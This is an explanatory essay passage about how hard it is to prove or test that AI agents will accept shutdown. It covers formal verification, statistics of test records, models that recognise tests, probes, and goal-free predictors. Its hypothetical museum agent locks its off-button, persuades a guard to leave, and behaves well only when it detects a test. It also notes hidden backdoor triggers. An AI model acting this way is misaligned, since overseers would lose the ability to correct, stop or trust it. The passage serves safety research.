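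Rice's theorem makes some errors unavoidable, but they could all be false alarms. A cautious checker could approve only programs for which it found a proof that the button would stay unlocked, and reject all others. It would reject many harmless programs but never approve a dangerous one.

The remaining disagreement is about whether a provable AI could be useful. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check software, works only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They think a machine that could help with epidemics or climate change could not be so restricted. CSER answers that even these problems are not arbitrary, but accepts that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice. Neither side estimates how much less capable an AI would have to be to make a proof possible.

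*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) recommends building AI from components with proven properties and combining them in ways that preserve those properties. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of calculation for each input, so it always finishes, and someone could in principle check its answer to every input. In practice, there would be far too many inputs.

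An easier method is to have a second program check each output and replace any it rejects with a harmless one. The combined system then meets the second program's standard by design, although that standard could be wrong.

Such a guarantee is easy to lose. Melo and colleagues note that a network that always finishes can become part of an agent that may never finish, if another program keeps feeding the network's outputs back to it. A judge that looks at one output at a time might also approve every step of a plan it would reject as a whole. The museum's agent could save a harmless-looking script on Monday and schedule it on Tuesday, and the script could lock the button on Wednesday. Melo and colleagues suggest forcing the agent to stop after a set number of steps. This makes its behaviour decidable, but they don't claim it makes the agent obedient.

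A proof may also no longer apply once the system changes. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can determine in general whether a safe system will still be safe after it next modifies itself. The argument applies Rice's theorem to modifications, so developers could again respond by allowing only modifications that come with a proof. Gumbau Mezquita considers such restrictions a sacrifice, because they rule out some changes that a general intelligence might make. Even without self-modification, a proof about the version of the agent the museum bought would not cover next month's update.

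### Guaranteed safe AI

The most developed plan for getting such proofs comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose co-authors include Bengio, Russell and Omohundro. Their approach has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
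- A *verifier* produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or a reliable upper bound on the probability that it won't.

For the museum, the world model might describe the computer, the wiring and the commands the agent can issue. The specification might require the agent to stop within one second whenever somebody presses the button. The verifier would have to show that no sequence of commands could prevent this. Finding the proof might be very hard, but a program of only a few hundred lines can check it. The museum could therefore let an untrusted AI search for the proof.

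Even a flawless proof can leave considerable doubt about a long task, because the proof is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a property proved for n steps will hold in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 1 in 100,000, that minimum is about 90% for 10,000 steps and 37% for 100,000.

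Dalrymple and colleagues argue that accurate models of the world must be possible, despite its complexity, because an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would need one itself. However, that model might exist only inside the AI, in a form that nobody can read. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. Accurate predictions would not be enough to ensure safety. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) warns that errors in a system's observations, memory or evaluation of plans can also lead to unsafe decisions.

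### Writing down "does not seek autonomy"

A verifier would need a mathematical definition of autonomy-seeking. If the museum's rule were "the button's wire stays connected", the agent could obey it and still persuade the night guard to go home. The museum might then try "the chance that the staff can stop the agent never falls", but an agent that worked well for a year would break this rule if the staff came to trust it and stopped watching.

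A better specification would have to distinguish earned trust from manipulation, and compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. It would also have to define permission and who can give it, because a thief's order doesn't count as permission.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe similar difficulties with requiring an AI never to harm anyone, never to lie, or always to follow human instructions. Developers can replace these requirements with something easier to measure, but Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The wire, for example, is a reasonable sign of control until an agent has a reason to keep it connected and bypass it.

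People are also hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including a range of possible human behaviour in the world model and requiring the proof to hold for all of it. This could work well for a robot arm that must not hit anyone, wherever they walk, but it works less well for persuasion. If the range includes a guard who might disconnect the button after reading any message, the agent can never send him one. If the range excludes him, the proof depends on the assumption that no real guard would act that way.

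Limits on what a system can do are easier to specify than its motives. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computer chips that provably stop after a certain time or have a remote kill switch. Such limits do not depend on what the system wants, but attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical hardware.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that guarantees could cover only some parts of a system. It gives the example of a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket but not one that recognises her mother the way she does. Developers can verify knowledge that a person or an AI can write out as code. A general willingness to accept correction may be as hard to write out as the physicist's ability to recognise her mother, and so hard to verify.

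Dalrymple later directed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government research agency (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*; ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). Its original aim was to build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers". In May 2026 its new director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on this had become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from training AI models to building verification tools, and its first focus is cybersecurity.

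This work could make it harder for an AI system to break into other computers, but the proofs are about software and infrastructure, not the motives of the AI systems that help build them. Ammann also expects that as AI systems do more of the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to check.

### What a perfect test record shows

Suppose a museum orders its agent to stop in 3,000 independent trials, and the agent complies every time. If its true failure rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)^3,000. That probability falls to 5% when p is about 1 in 1,000, so the museum can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that. The true rate could be zero, but it could also be 1 in 1,000, which would mean about 1,000 failures in a million uses.

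The museum would need about three million trials without a failure to lower the bound to 1 in a million. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted shutdown in all 1,000 trials of one test, which by the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on its failure rate in that test only.

The calculation also requires independent trials. Suppose the museum wrote 30 scenarios and ran each 100 times. If the agent always responds the same way to a given scenario, the 3,000 trials provide no more information than 30. The upper bound then rises from 0.1% to about 10%.

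The trials must also resemble real use. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a self-driving car's safety record might stop predicting its future safety if other drivers became more aggressive around such cars. People may also look for weaknesses that testers missed. OpenAI and others tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

### Models that recognise tests

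An agent could make the trials unrepresentative by behaving differently when it recognises a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 language models could recognise tests. They gave the models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real conversations and coding sessions, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real transcript. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three closed model families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored highest.

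Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their results don't show how often models suspect unprompted that they are being tested, or whether they act on that suspicion. They do cite some evidence that models raise the possibility themselves. In 2025 Anthropic reported that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced such suspicions rose from 20% to 80% during training. Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

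Tests may become harder to disguise as models get larger. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) finds that small models respond mainly to a few telltale phrases, while those with around 12 billion parameters reason more about the situation. Removing the phrases might therefore hide a test from a small model but not from a larger one.

Suppose an agent recognises 99% of tests and always complies when it does, but resists 1% of the time when it thinks the situation is real. It would fail 1 in 10,000 tests on average, so it would have about a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 trials. If it never mistook real use for a test, it would resist about 10,000 times in a million real uses. No model that Li and colleagues tested recognised tests nearly that reliably. A model that recognises a test can also look worse than it is, because it may misbehave when it knows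 that nothing real is at stake.

### Looking inside the model

Developers can examine a model's internal activity as well as its answers. A *probe* is a simple formula, trained on labelled examples, that estimates some property from that activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale from guessing to perfect.

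Researchers can also alter the activity directly, which they call *steering*. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, finds that the internal signals of test recognition persist when researchers reword the prompts and that steering can change them. Li and colleagues cite several other studies in which changing these signals altered how safely models behaved. The museum could use steering to suppress its agent's recognition of a test and see whether the agent still accepted shutdown. That would be a better test, though the altered agent might differ in other ways from the one the museum planned to use.

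A probe for the intention to seek autonomy would be more useful. To train one, researchers need examples of that intention, which they may have to create artificially. The probe might then miss the same intention when it arose naturally. Inspection also can't rule out the worst case. Dalrymple and colleagues note that somebody could plant a hidden trigger in a model, and that the trigger would be cryptographically hard to detect.

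Inspection is still useful because it may catch what tests miss. If tests and a probe each miss 1 in 100 unsafe agents, and their mistakes are independent, together they will miss only 1 in 10,000. But if researchers used the tests to label the probe's training examples, the probe may have learned to make the same mistakes.

### Predictors without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues propose building a powerful but non-agentic "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions instead of pursuing goals in the world. Unlike the museum's agent, it would have no unfinished task to protect from a shutdown.

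A predictor could still acquire a goal by accident. Suppose developers reward a system whenever its forecast of the museum's visitor numbers comes true, and the museum publishes the forecasts. A forecast that Friday will be crowded may keep people away, which would make it wrong, while a forecast that Friday will be dull and empty may also keep people away, which would make it right. The system could learn to make forecasts that influence people in ways that make the forecasts come true.

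Bengio and colleagues would try to prevent this by making the training objective independent of the system's interactions with the world. For example, developers could score its forecasts only against old records. Bengio and colleagues also suggest asking the system only counterfactual questions, such as how many people would come if nobody saw the forecast. They describe these measures as reducing the risk that agency will emerge, which does not guarantee that it won't.

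Even if the predictor has no goals, its users can turn it into an agent. A user could ask it which command is most likely to get the catalogue finished by morning, carry out that command, report the result and ask again. The correct answer might be a command that locks the off-button. The predictor would have no preference about whether anyone followed its advice, but the predictor and the loop together would choose actions for their expected effect on a goal. Developers already run agents this way using language models, which began as predictors of text.

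Bengio and colleagues also suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates how likely another system's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. This could make the loop safer, but only if its builders include the guardrail. They would also have to define what the guardrail should block, which is as hard as writing a specification for a verifier.

### Ranking the evidence

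The table ranks kinds of mind by the best evidence people could get about whether they will seek autonomy, not by how likely they are to obey. For example, a brain emulation would be easier to examine than a dog, but it would probably care more about its freedom.

The absence of autonomy-seeking is easier to prove or test in agents trained by reward than in language models, because developers can often test these agents millions of times in the simulation they trained in, and because the agents have never read about AI tests. It is at least as hard to prove or test in a group as in the group's least understood member. It may be harder, because a proof that each agent accepts its own shutdown would not show that none of them will restart another.

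| Rank | Kind of mind | Best available evidence | Main remaining doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Programmed agents built from proven components | Mathematical proof | Whether the specification and world model are right |
| 2 | Predictors without goals | The way developers trained them, and limits on what they can do | Whether they have acquired goals, and what users connect them to |
| 3 | Agents trained by reward | Very large numbers of simulated trials, and proofs of some narrow properties | How they will behave outside the simulation |
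| 4 | Language models | Many tests, supported by probes and steering | Whether they behave the same way outside tests |
| 5 | Brain emulations | Repeated trials on copies, and knowledge of human psychology | Whether a copy is hiding its intentions |
| 6 | Domesticated animals | Long experience of their behaviour and breeding | How they will react to unfamiliar threats |
| 7 | Wild animals | Observation of their behaviour | What an individual animal will do |
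| 8 | Evolved aliens | Their behaviour, if we ever met any, and general expectations about evolution | Almost everything about their motives |
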